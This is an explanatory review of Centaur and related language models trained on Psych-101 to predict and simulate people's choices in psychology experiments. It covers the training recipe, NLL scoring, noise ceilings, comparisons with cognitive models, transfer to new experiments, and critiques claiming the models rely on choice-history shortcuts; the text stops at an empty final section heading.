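# Language models trained to predict participants' choices, used as simulated participants

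## How a language model is trained to predict participants' choices

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Psychologists and computer scientists have recently trained such models on records of what people chose in experiments or answered in surveys. The trained model forecasts a person's next choice by assigning a probability to each option. A researcher can also use these probabilities to draw a choice at random, add it to the record, and ask for the next one, so that the model simulates the person.

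The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They say Centaur can both predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. Most of the dispute about such models concerns how far success at prediction carries over to simulation.

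### One session as text

In one of the simplest experiments in the training data, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, B and C, trying to collect as many points as possible. Each choice can win or lose points. Binz and colleagues turn a session like this into a text transcript, which starts with the instructions, addressed to "you", and then lists each choice and its result in order, one per line. The first of these lines is "You press <<C>> and get –8 points." The participant then switches to B and gets 0 points, then presses B again and gets 1.

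The double angle brackets mark what the participant did. Everything outside them came from the experimenter, including the instructions, the letters on the machines and the payoffs. At each opening bracket, the model takes all the text up to that point, ending in "You press <<", and outputs a probability for whatever follows. For the first choice, the model can use only the instructions. For the second, it can also use the fact that this participant chose C and lost 8 points, and by the hundredth it can use ninety-nine earlier choices and their outcomes.

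That example is shortened. *Centaur*, the preprint of the same work (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), includes longer ones. In one, the machines are U and P, P always pays zero, and the participant plays twenty games of ten choices each. Responses can also be longer than a single key press. In a memory experiment, the participant types the missing half of a word pair, and the transcript keeps the typing errors, so at one point the correct prediction is the misspelling "ARIGCULTURE".

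Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, who repeated the training on fourteen smaller models, split a transcript into four parts: the instructions I, the stimuli S, the feedback F and the choices C. In their notation, the model estimates

P(C_{t+1} | I, S_{1:t+1}, F_{1:t}, C_{1:t}),

that is, the probability of the next choice given the instructions, every stimulus up to and including the one now on the screen, and all past feedback and past choices. The last item, the participant's own earlier responses, is the choice history. In training it is always the real person's history. Forecasting on those terms is one-step prediction: whatever the model forecast on the last trial, the transcript moves on with what the person actually did.

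### From scores to probabilities, and how to grade them

Language models work in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. A base model is trained only to make this distribution fit ordinary text. Its developers run it over a huge collection of documents and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Post-trained models, which include the chatbots most people know, are base models that have been trained further, usually to make them helpful assistants or better reasoners.

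Centaur starts from a base model, and there is a reason to prefer one. Developers of assistants reward the right answer, whereas a forecast of people has to leave room for the wrong answers that people give. (Strictly speaking, Centaur has had further training too, so it is post-trained in the literal sense. The label normally refers to assistants and reasoners.)

Researchers score a model's predictions by their negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For each response, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, then average over responses. The NLL is measured in nats, and lower is better. For example, if a model gives the first press of C in the slot-machine transcript a probability of 0.5, with no earlier presses to predict from, then gives the switch to B 0.9 and the second press of B 0.7, the three terms are 0.693, 0.105 and 0.357. Their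 average, 0.385, is the NLL. A model that always gives k options equal probability scores ln k, which is 0.693 for two options.

The logarithm gives a large penalty to confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If the participant had gone back to C on the third trial, which the model had given a probability of only 0.3, that term would have been 1.204 and the average 0.667, barely better than guessing. Lower scores are better, and the model gets the lowest average score by matching the frequencies in the population. If 70% of people with a given history press B, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.611 nats on average, while a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.765, which is worse than a coin flip.

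Some responses, such as the typed words or "somewhat high", contain several tokens. Binz and colleagues sum the tokens' NLLs within each response, then average across responses. Experiments with long answers or many options therefore tend to have larger NLLs, so comparing raw scores across tasks is not very informative.

### Earlier models of choice

Psychologists had models that output choice probabilities long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. A domain-specific cognitive model is a small hand-built model of behaviour in one kind of task. For bandit tasks, the field's name for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, a standard choice is a learning rule named after Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. It keeps a running value V for each machine, and after each payoff r it moves the value of the chosen machine part of the way towards that payoff:

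V ← V + α(r − V),

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Let both values start at 0 and set α to 0.5. Losing 8 points on C takes its value to −4. The model then multiplies the values by a sensitivity parameter, say 0.5, and applies the same exponential formula that a language model applies to its token scores. B comes out with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88.

The version in the preprint by Binz and colleagues has six free parameters: two learning rates (for payoffs above and below expectation), a starting value, and three weights (for an option's value, for repeating the last choice, and for how often the person has chosen that option before). They assembled 14 cognitive and statistical models to cover most of their experiments. For the main comparison, they fitted each model with a single set of parameters for all participants in the training data. These models also output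 probabilities, so the NLL applies to them as it does to a language model.

A reader can inspect and dispute a model with six parameters, but such a model is limited in scope. A rule about slot-machine payoffs, for example, can't take in a list of word pairs. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) sought wider scope with CENTaUR, the predecessor of Centaur. They left LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model, unchanged. They gave it a description of each decision and took the activations of its final layer, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to those numbers to predict which option people chose.

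The data came from two kinds of task. One was a set of more than 13,000 choices between gambles with stated odds, on which 14,711 people made over a million decisions. The other was the horizon task, a bandit task in which 60 participants chose between two slot machines and the number of remaining choices varied. Binz and Schulz prompted the model with one gamble choice or one short bandit game at a time, leaving out what the person had done earlier in the experiment. In Centaur (2025), by contrast, training changes the computation throughout the network, and the input is the entire session.

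### Centaur's recipe

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a narrower set of data. Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would take a great deal of hardware, so Binz and colleagues used QLoRA, a technique that needs less. The "Q" stands for "quantized", which here means that they stored each weight of the base model in four bits, allowing only sixteen levels. They then kept these weights fixed during fine-tuning. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up roughly 35 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one large graphics processor.

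The trainable part is a set of low-rank adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. The adapter adds a second, much thinner path beside it:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Here α is a fixed setting that controls how strongly the adapter counts, and is unrelated to the learning rate above. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ is h by r and L₂ is r by o, where r, the rank, is small. Binz and colleagues set r to 8. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the frozen part has about 67 million numbers and the two adapter matrices together have about 131,000. Across the whole network, the adapters add roughly 100 million numbers, or 0.15%, to the parameter count, and Centaur differs from Llama only in those numbers.

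They attached adapters to all the linear layers of the network and trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data). Longer training led to overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and predicts new ones less well. With a batch size of 32, one pass over some 60,000 transcripts required fewer than two thousand updates. Training took about five days on one A100 processor.

The remaining ingredient is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. In ordinary language-model training every token counts. Binz and colleagues counted only the tokens of human responses and masked out the rest:

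loss = −(1/|R|) Σ_{t∈R} ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where R is the set of positions that hold a response. This is the NLL again, apart from small differences in how to average over long answers, so the training target and the usual yardstick are nearly the same thing. The masked text still enters as input. The model just gets no credit for predicting it.

The dataset has 253,597,411 tokens for 10,681,650 choices, or about 24 tokens per choice. Without the mask, the great majority of the training signal would come from text that no participant produced. Some of that text is instructions, which a model could memorise because they are almost identical for everyone in the same experiment. Some is payoffs, many of which are random draws that no model could predict.

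Because of masking, fine-tuning does not teach the model how slot machines pay out, so a simulation needs another source for the outcomes.

The second concerns responses that people withhold. In the go/no-go task, participants press a key for one colour and hold back for another. A press appears in the transcript as <<X>>, while a withheld press appears as "press nothing", without brackets. A loss computed only on bracketed text therefore includes every press and omits every withheld one. Even when there is a press, the model has almost nothing left to predict after the opening bracket, because X is the only key. The loss therefore leaves out whether the participant presses at all, which is the decision the experiment is designed to study. This problem affects only a few tasks in the dataset.

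### Psych-101 and Psych-201

Centaur's training transcripts make up Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments and 60,092 participants. Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public trial-by-trial data, could be put into words without losing much information, and together covered many areas of psychology. They wrote the transcriptions by hand, staying close to the original instructions but simplifying in places. The experiments include a large group of bandit tasks, along with choices between described gambles, memory tests, category learning (such as predicting the weather from tarot cards), and multi-step planning tasks in which one choice leads to the next. A miscellaneous group includes picking the odd one out of three objects.

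Oh and Gobet put the median session length at 4,183 tokens and the longest at 44,599, so a model that can process only a few thousand tokens at once misses the later part of many sessions.

Some tasks contribute far more choices to Psych-101 than others. In the balloon task, participants pump up a virtual balloon for points and try to stop before it bursts, and each pump counts as a separate response. The preprint lists 1,496,974 choices from 1,331 people for this task, about 14% of the dataset's total. The horizon task has 29,120 choices from 26 people. A loss that weights responses equally will give more weight to tasks where people press the same key many times in a row.

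The participants are also a skewed sample. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data are strongly biased towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and biased against experiments that can't be expressed in words. The transcripts also omit most information about the participants, such as age, personality or income. Oh and Gobet point out that each participant appears in only one experiment. A model can therefore learn how people in general behave in a hundred tasks, but not how one person's gambling relates to the same person's memory.

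Binz, Akata and colleagues collected the successor to Psych-101, Psych-201, for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They put out a public call asking researchers to submit their own data as transcripts in the same bracketed format, and lightly checked the submissions for errors. Psych-201 holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. They describe it as 3.5 times the size of Psych-101, which is correct for the number of participants, but it has only about 2.4 times as many responses, so the average participant contributed fewer choices than in Psych-101.

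Psych-201 covers a wider range of tasks. It adds many language experiments, such as judging whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, along with moral dilemmas, economic games between players and simple perceptual judgements. It also includes studies of children and several cross-cultural studies, and it records details such as participants' age, nationality and questionnaire answers. Each participant's data still come from a single experiment.

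### Two ways to use the forecasts

To simulate a choice, a program draws an option at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives B 0.7 and C 0.3, the draw picks B about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, divides every score z before the exponential step, which can sharpen or flatten the odds. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the split becomes roughly 84 to 16, and as T approaches 0 the model always picks B. Temperature 1 is therefore the right setting for reproducing the variety of a human population with a model trained to match its choice frequencies.

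Repeating this through a whole session produces a synthetic participant. The researcher writes the instructions, samples a first choice from the model, and uses a separate program to calculate the payoff. Both the choice and the payoff are added to the transcript, and the model then predicts the second choice from a history containing its own first choice. Binz and colleagues call this open-loop simulation. On the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the developers advise describing new experiments in terms of button presses where possible, because most of the training data takes that form. Researchers hope to use these simulations to try out an experiment before paying anyone to take part, for example to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. For that purpose, the full sequence of choices and outcomes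 has to look human, not just each choice predicted from a real person's history.

The survey counterpart is the silicon sample, in which the prompt describes a respondent, perhaps by age, sex, education and nationality, and then gives a question with its answer options. Sampling one answer for each of a thousand descriptions produces results that look like an opinion poll. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of behaviour, gives the general form as the probability of a behaviour y given the person's characteristics x, the context c and relevant background knowledge. An experiment like the slot-machine task supplies almost nothing about x directly, so the model has to infer what the person is like from a long choice history. A survey prompt usually describes the person and includes little or no history. Some later models are trained on survey data for this purpose, including Socrates,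 by Kolluri and colleagues, which learns from large social-science surveys that record respondents' demographics.

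## What a good fit to human choices measures

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur's one-step predictions far more thoroughly than its simulations. They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and kept the other 10% for testing. On 992,867 choices by the held-out participants, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44. Llama, the same model without fine-tuning, scored 0.58, and the domain-specific cognitive models scored 0.56.

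Raising e to the power of minus the NLL gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the choice the person made. This is 0.64 for Centaur, 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the cognitive models, so training on ten million choices raised the typical probability by about eight percentage points. The gain on a single choice is small, with a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the spread of the individual scores) of 0.20. The gain adds up over a session. At 0.14 nats per choice, the real sequence of 100 choices is e^14, or about 1.2 million, times as probable under Centaur as under Llama.

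Centaur comes first whether every response or every task counts equally, but the order of Llama and the cognitive models depends on which average is used. The preprint by Binz and colleagues lists scores for 40 tasks, 32 of which have a cognitive model. If those 32 tasks count equally, the averages are 0.52 for Centaur, 0.66 for Llama and 0.73 for the cognitive models, where lower is better. Llama, which was not trained on participants' choices, then beats the models that psychologists built for these tasks. Counting every response equally instead gives more weight to tasks like the balloon task, where even the cognitive model gives the actual response a probability of 0.91, and less to tasks with many options.

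Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one experiment, but the table in their preprint shows two exceptions. Centaur scored 1.44 against the cognitive model's 1.41 on a grammar test, and 0.40 against 0.36 on the horizon task, where lower scores are better in both cases.

### The noise ceiling

It is impossible to judge from the number alone whether 0.44 is good. Suppose that, among people with the same history, a share p_i chooses option i, and the model forecasts q_i. The expected NLL then splits into two parts:

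NLL = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The first sum is the entropy of the choices, which measures how variable people are and does not depend on the model. The second is the model's error, which is never negative and is zero only when the forecast matches the true shares.

In the earlier example, where 70% of people press B, a perfect forecast scores 0.611. If 90% press B, a perfect forecast scores 0.325, and a mistaken forecast of 80% still scores 0.362. The mistaken forecast in the predictable task gets a much better NLL than the perfect forecast in the noisy one. The noise ceiling is the score of a model with no error of its own. (It is a ceiling for the log-likelihood, where higher is better. For the NLL it is a floor.)

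When two models predict the same choices, the entropy of those choices cancels in the difference between their losses. The 0.14-nat difference between Llama and Centaur is therefore entirely a reduction in error, but Centaur's remaining error is unknown. Centaur's predictions would be almost perfect if the entropy averaged 0.43 nats, but if it averaged 0.20, fine-tuning would have removed only a little over a third of Llama's error.

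Measuring scores relative to guessing allows comparison between tasks with different numbers of options. Oh and Gobet compute (ln k − NLL)/ln k for the 34 experiments that have a cognitive model and a fixed number of options, k. Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. On this scale, Centaur's published scores average 0.47 and the cognitive models' scores average 0.30. However, no model can reach 1 when people's choices vary unpredictably, so the distance from 0.47 to the best possible score remains unknown.

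Estimating the ceiling directly requires many people to face the same question in the same circumstances, so that their disagreement measures the noise. This never happens in most of Psych-101, because what a person knows on trial fifty depends on their forty-nine earlier choices. Binz and colleagues therefore estimated the ceiling for only two experiments: choices13k, a large set of choices between gambles, and an intertemporal choice task, in which people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Centaur scored well above the estimated ceiling in both.

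Centaur can beat the ceiling because it uses information that the usual estimate of the ceiling leaves out. The estimate treats each response as an independent draw from the population, while Centaur can learn from the transcript how a particular person tends to choose. If half of all people always take the gamble and half always take the sure amount, someone who sees one choice in isolation can do no better than forecast 50%, which puts the ceiling at a log loss of 0.693. A model that has seen the person's first few answers can forecast the rest almost perfectly.

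Binz and colleagues checked this by giving Centaur each question without the earlier ones. Its performance fell to that of the cognitive models, about half of the estimated ceiling. So in these two experiments, all of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models came from the person's earlier trials. This makes sense especially for the intertemporal task, where a program sets each new offer from the last answer to close in on the amount at which the person is indifferent. The earlier trials are therefore highly informative about the next response.

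A model's score can also be implausibly good. In the tile-revealing task, participants uncover squares on a seven-by-seven board. Centaur scored 1.87, while several of the smaller models that Oh and Gobet trained scored 0.00 after rounding, meaning they predicted each person's choice of square with near certainty. People are not that predictable, so something in the transcripts or in the way the models process them probably reveals the answer. Oh and Gobet's main averages exclude the task because it has no published cognitive model.

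### Whether the cognitive models had a fair chance

In the main comparison, each cognitive model had one pooled set of parameters for all participants, which in the intertemporal task means a single level of patience. A pooled model makes the same forecast for a very patient person and a very impatient one when they face the same offer, however many of their answers it has been given. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each participant and test them on other trials by the same person. They call the pooled procedure a disadvantage for traditional models, but used it in their own tests for consistency.

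Parameters are pooled because the test concerns new people, and nobody can fit parameters to a person who has not yet made any choices. But Centaur receives the new person's previous choices when it predicts the next one. A matching baseline would start with parameters typical of the training participants and re-estimate them after each response, using standard Bayesian methods.

Some of the scores are consistent with pooling having substantially lowered the cognitive models' fit. On a scale where guessing is 0, Oh and Gobet report 0.56 for Centaur and 0.27 for the cognitive models in a group of decision-making experiments that includes the choices13k and intertemporal tasks. The gap is much narrower in bandit tasks (0.46 against 0.39), where a cognitive model does follow the individual, since its running values depend on what that person chose and won. But pooling can't be the whole explanation,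 because the gap is also wide in multi-step planning tasks (0.32 against 0.11), where the baselines include reinforcement-learning models that update on each person's outcomes.

In one experiment, Binz and colleagues fitted cognitive models to each participant separately. Participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts. When all participants shared one set of parameters, the cognitive model's NLL was 0.19 and Centaur's was 0.06. With individual parameters, a weighted combination of two simple rules, with only two free parameters, performed about as well as Centaur. It scored 71.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and each added parameter, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). However, Binz and colleagues found this combination by inspecting choices that Centaur predicted well and an earlier rule did not, and they fitted each person's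 parameters to the same choices that they then scored. These steps gave the small model advantages that an off-the-shelf model would lack.

Some of the baselines were simply poor. The gardening task has two options, so guessing scores 0.69. The cognitive model scored 0.91.

The comparison also puts language models at a disadvantage. A cognitive model divides its probability among the permitted options. Namazova and colleagues, following Binz and colleagues' procedure, computed a language model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, so any probability assigned to other words left less for the permitted options. This may be part of why Llama does worse than a coin flip on some two-option tasks, scoring 0.73 on intertemporal choice and 0.76 on choices between described gambles. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore come from learning the answer format, which is easier to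 learn than how people choose.

Socrates, the model trained on social-science surveys, is an extreme case. Oh and Gobet ran its 8-billion-parameter version on Psych-101 and got an average NLL of 15.07, which corresponds to a probability of about one in three million for the actual response. They attribute the result to Socrates having learned to predict the answers of a population, whereas Psych-101 requires following one person through a session. That difference can't explain a score this bad, because a model that guessed at random among the permitted keys would average about 1. Socrates must have put most of its probability on responses other than the permitted keys.

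Fine-tuning in general does not produce Centaur's gain. Binz and colleagues tested three other versions of Llama that developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, role-play or reasoning, and none predicted people's choices better than the base model did.

### From new people to new experiments

Every held-out participant took part in an experiment that was also in Centaur's training data, with the same instructions and kinds of stimuli. A good score therefore shows that Centaur has learned how people behave in those experiments. Binz and colleagues drew a larger conclusion, comparing their test to a "cognitive decathlon", an old proposal to test rival models of the mind against each other on ten experiments, and writing that Centaur had won the equivalent of 16 decathlons.

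Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that this path leads to a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise grants the strong scores and questions the step from reproducing behaviour to sharing the mechanisms behind it. These objections concern what good prediction means, and they would stand even if Centaur predicted every experiment ever run. Whether it predicts experiments outside its training data is a separate matter, which Binz and colleagues tested in three steps of increasing difficulty. Here are the NLLs, with the typical probability of the actual choice in brackets:

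| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) | 0.69 (0.50) |
| New structure (three-armed bandit) | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) | 1.10 (0.33) |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | none | not given |

The magic-carpet experiment is a version of the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some randomness, to one of two places where the participant makes a second choice. In Psych-101, participants take spaceships to planets, and this version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.50 on held-out participants in the spaceship versions, so its predictions were almost as good with the new story. The cognitive model's score also barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61, as expected, because the model never receives the story. The test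 rules out one specific failure, that Centaur's predictions depended on words like "spaceship".

The three-armed bandit, known as Maggie's farm, adds a third option to the horizon task. Psych-101 has bandits with two options and with more than three, but none with three. Centaur's lead over the cognitive model is very large here, but the cognitive model used parameters fitted to the horizon task, where it had beaten Centaur. A parameter such as sensitivity to value depends on the size of the payoffs, so parameters that suit one bandit task can be badly wrong for another. The cognitive model's score of 0.98 shows that its fitted parameters did not carry over. It is weak evidence against the learning rule, because a researcher would normally refit the parameters for a new task.

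The logical reasoning test uses questions based on the American law school admission test. Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101, and no training task was close enough to supply a cognitive baseline. But the experiment comes from an article by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths on how well people judge their own performance, which is also the source of the grammar test in Psych-101. Oh and Gobet report that participants in the grammar test answer questions with five alternatives and type estimates of how well they did. If the logic experiment has the same layout, some of Centaur's gain over Llama could come from having been trained on that layout.

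Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur and Llama on six more experiments from outside the training data, including moral dilemmas, economic games and a long sequential decision task. Centaur had a significantly better NLL than Llama in five of them. In the sequential decision task, the difference was not significant (p = 0.144).

The researchers also looked for signs that Llama had memorised the training experiments from the internet, and found none. That check covered each transcript only up to the first human choice. It could detect memorised instructions, but not general knowledge of published findings, which Llama may have learned from articles about the same kinds of experiment.

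In the broadest transfer test, in 2026, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with its base model on Psych-201 tasks that were not in Centaur's training set. Centaur predicted people better, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. Turning base models into assistants or reasoners made their predictions worse, by an average of 0.11 and 0.14 respectively. Centaur's gain on unfamiliar tasks is therefore real and about twice the size of those losses, but it is modest by the usual conventions for d.

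Namazova and colleagues found the opposite with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants sort cards by a hidden rule (colour, shape or number) that changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this task, and a small, domain-specific model predicted people's choices better. This comparison is also uneven, because the small model was designed for the task and fitted to data from it. Together with the Maggie's farm result, this suggests that which model predicts better depends heavily on which one was fitted to data from the new experiment. A psychologist who has such data may get better predictions from a small model, but Centaur can make a reasonable forecast without any.

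### Model size and what it buys

One might assume that Centaur's fit depends on its 70 billion parameters. Oh and Gobet tested this with their fourteen smaller models, which have between 135 million and 14 billion. They average over 38 tasks and count each task equally, so their numbers are not comparable with 0.44. On their scale Centaur scores 0.524. (Their rerun of Centaur, on newer software, agreed closely with the published scores across experiments, with a correlation of 0.994.)

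Within Psych-101, model size made very little difference to how well models predicted choices, and fine-tuning improved predictions roughly ten times as much. The main comparison uses eight models that can process equally long transcripts, five from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from the Llama family. Fine-tuning lowered their NLL by 0.188 nats on average, which multiplied the typical probability of the actual choice by 1.21. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family lowered it by 0.019 nats, which multiplied that probability by 1.02. Going from 1 to 8 billion in the Llama family lowered it by 0.024 nats.

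A smaller model can make up for its size with more trainable parameters in its adapters. Matching Centaur took 8 billion parameters with adapters of rank 4, but 0.6 billion were enough with rank 32. Adding participants from the same experiments helped less and less. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data for the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain shrank, from 0.016 nats at the first doubling to 0.008 at the fourth.

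All eight models ended up with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) between 0.509 and 0.537 nats. Oh and Gobet read this narrow range as a sign that the models are close to the noise ceiling, and propose using small models to estimate that ceiling. Any model's expected NLL is at least as large as the entropy of the choices, so a good score shows that behaviour is at least that predictable, but it could be more so. Eight models with the same training data, the same objective and similar architectures could all miss the same pattern, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that next-choice training may be unable to extract some of the structure in Psych-101.

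The models differed much more on new experiments. Oh and Gobet ran the same eight models on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that none of them had trained on. The scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread of 0.244 nats, nearly nine times as wide as before. Larger models did clearly better. The averages include three experiments with continuous or mixed answers and very large NLLs, but the models still differ more without them. On the other fifteen, which have a fixed set of options, the models range from 0.26 to 0.45 on the scale where guessing is 0, compared with 0.45 to 0.48 on Psych-101.

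Fine-tuning also became less dependable. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the study's best base model within Psych-101, but only three did on the new experiments. Centaur averaged 0.82 on those experiments (lower is better), ahead of that base model's 0.87 but behind the 0.79 of a fine-tuned Qwen3 a fifth of its size.

In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the colour it spells out. Before any fine-tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.28 on this task (lower is better), which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.76 for the participant's actual response. After training on Psych-101, its score rose to 0.63, a probability of 0.53, so learning to predict people in other tasks had made it worse at predicting them in this one. Centaur scored 0.15, a probability of 0.86. Yet by Oh and Gobet's measure, Centaur and the fine-tuned Qwen3 fit Psych-101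 about equally well.

Many ways of forecasting choices can agree on the experiments in the training data and disagree elsewhere, and the Psych-101 score does not show which of them a model has learned. Small differences in that score are therefore of little use to a researcher who wants forecasts for a new kind of experiment. Testing the candidate models on experiments that none of them has seen, preferably ones close to the planned study, is more informative. Oh and Gobet suspect that training on a wider range of experiments would improve transfer more than adding participants to the existing ones, but they kept all 160 experiments in every training subset, so their results can't settle this.

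## Which information the predictions rest on

A model could use several kinds of information in a transcript to predict the next choice, and a good score does not show which it used. Critics suspect that Centaur mostly continues the pattern in the participant's earlier responses and makes little use of the experiment itself. If they are right, its fit reveals little about how people respond to payoffs, gambles or tarot cards. This also matters for simulation, where there are no human responses and the model can only continue the pattern in its own earlier choices.

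### The shortcut hypothesis

Earlier responses alone can be enough to predict a participant's choices well. Suppose a participant in the slot-machine task repeats the previous choice 85% of the time. A forecaster using only that habit scores 0.42 nats, against 0.69 for guessing. Earlier responses also provide indirect evidence about the payoffs. People tend to return to a machine that has paid well, so a run of Bs suggests that B pays well, even to a model that isn't given the payoffs.

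Oh and Gobet state the hypothesis in terms of the instruction I, the stimuli S, the feedback F and the choice history C. In its strong form, which they call history sufficiency,

C_{t+1} ⊥ {I, S, F} | C_{1:t},

where ⊥ means "is independent of". For a forecaster who already has the choice history, the other three parts would add nothing, and a model could ignore them without losing accuracy. The weak form, format sufficiency, is that the model uses the layout of the transcript, such as the place in each round where a choice comes, but not the content of the lines.

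Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from regularities in the sequence of people's choices. Because this is a claim about degree, it could be true even if history sufficiency and format sufficiency are both false.

### Removing the task, or removing the history

Xie and Zhu gave Centaur altered prompts from four experiments, and in two of them they deleted the task and kept the choices. One was a bandit task with 30 options, in which neighbouring options give similar rewards. The altered prompt kept the list of permitted responses, a marker for each new block and the participant's choices, but left out the payoffs and the explanation of the rewards. The other was a judgement task in which people estimate a value from several cues. Without the cues, the prompt contained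 only a sequence of numbers, each chosen from nine possible answers. Xie and Zhu report that Centaur still predicted the choices better than the domain-specific cognitive models.

For the other experiments, they instead kept the task and deleted the choice history, so Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation. Centaur underperformed in one of these experiments, in which participants choose between two products using expert ratings.

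Beating the cognitive models is easier than it sounds, because Centaur did it on one task with almost no information about the task. Oh and Gobet later ran Centaur on the 30-option bandit with only the choices and a line listing the permitted responses. It scored 2.62, ahead of the cognitive model's 2.76 (lower is better). Guessing scores 3.40 and Centaur with the whole transcript scored 1.82, so without the task information it kept only about half of its advantage over guessing. In the judgement task it kept about a quarter, and its score of 1.94 was practically level with the cognitive model's 1.92.

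The failures without choice history are also hard to interpret, because two parts of a transcript can be useful only in combination. Suppose participants choose between two products using ratings from two experts who always disagree. Half of the participants always follow one expert, and half always follow the other. A model given only the ratings can predict choices no better than chance. The same is true of a model given only the earlier key presses, if each expert's favourite is equally likely to be on either key. A model given both can work out which expert a person follows after a few trials, and then predict that person's choices with near certainty. A model that fails without the choice history may therefore have been using it to work out how the person responds to the task, rather than ignoring the task.

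### An instruction to always output J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, also used four tasks. Two were the 30-option bandit and the cue judgement task. The third was a gardening task, in which participants see how leafy and branchy a tree is and press I to plant it or J to reject it. The last was a task on learning from rewards across several goals. They altered the prompts in three ways:

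- They removed the instruction and kept the record of the trials.
- They removed everything except the bracketed choices.
- They replaced the instruction with an order to "always output the character J" after every opening bracket, whatever the rest of the text contained, and kept the record of the trials.

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all four tasks, and Llama in two, when the instruction was removed or replaced. It beat the cognitive models in two of the four tasks when given only the bracketed choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

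However, in every task, Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better with the intact prompt than with any of the altered ones (p = 0.006 for one comparison and p < 0.001 for the rest). If the bracketed choices contained everything Centaur used, removing the rest of the prompt should not have made its predictions worse. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but add that the intact prompts may also have had an advantage because they resemble the training data.

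They describe the four tasks as those in which Centaur captures human behaviour best. In the published scores, these tasks have the widest gaps between Centaur and the cognitive model, but a gap can be wide because the cognitive model predicts poorly, as it does in the gardening task. When Oh and Gobet gave Centaur only the choice history for this task, it scored 0.69 (lower is better), the same as a coin flip and still better than the cognitive model's 0.91. Beating the cognitive model on this task is therefore not evidence that Centaur found any useful cue.

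The misleading instruction was to press J every time. Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted real participants, who had never seen that instruction and pressed I whenever they wanted to plant a tree. The model's input therefore shows a person who receives a strict order and then ignores it, and a good forecaster should expect that person to go on ignoring it. Predicting I may not mean that Centaur failed to understand the instruction, although this looks like the most telling of the three tests.

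A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a forecaster understands the instruction perfectly and is 90% sure that the participant will obey it. Obedient participants press J 99% of the time, and the others press J half the time. If the participant's first press is I, the probability that they are obedient falls from 90% to 15%, and the forecast for J on the next trial is 0.57. After a second I, the probability of obedience is below half a percent, and the forecast for J is back to 0.50. From then on, the instruction has almost no effect on the predictions. In the cue judgement task, every answer is a number, so participants disobey the instruction on every trial.

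A model that can't make sense of the instruction would therefore score about the same on this test as one that understands it but gives more weight to what the participant does. Liu and Ding do not discuss the second possibility. Scoring only the first response would help to tell the two apart, because the transcript contains no disobedience at that point and a model that understands the instruction should give J a high probability. Transcripts of people who actually received the instruction and obeyed it would also help. Because the result is an average over a long session, it is not evidence that Centaur understands instructions or that it doesn't.

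### Masking one part at a time

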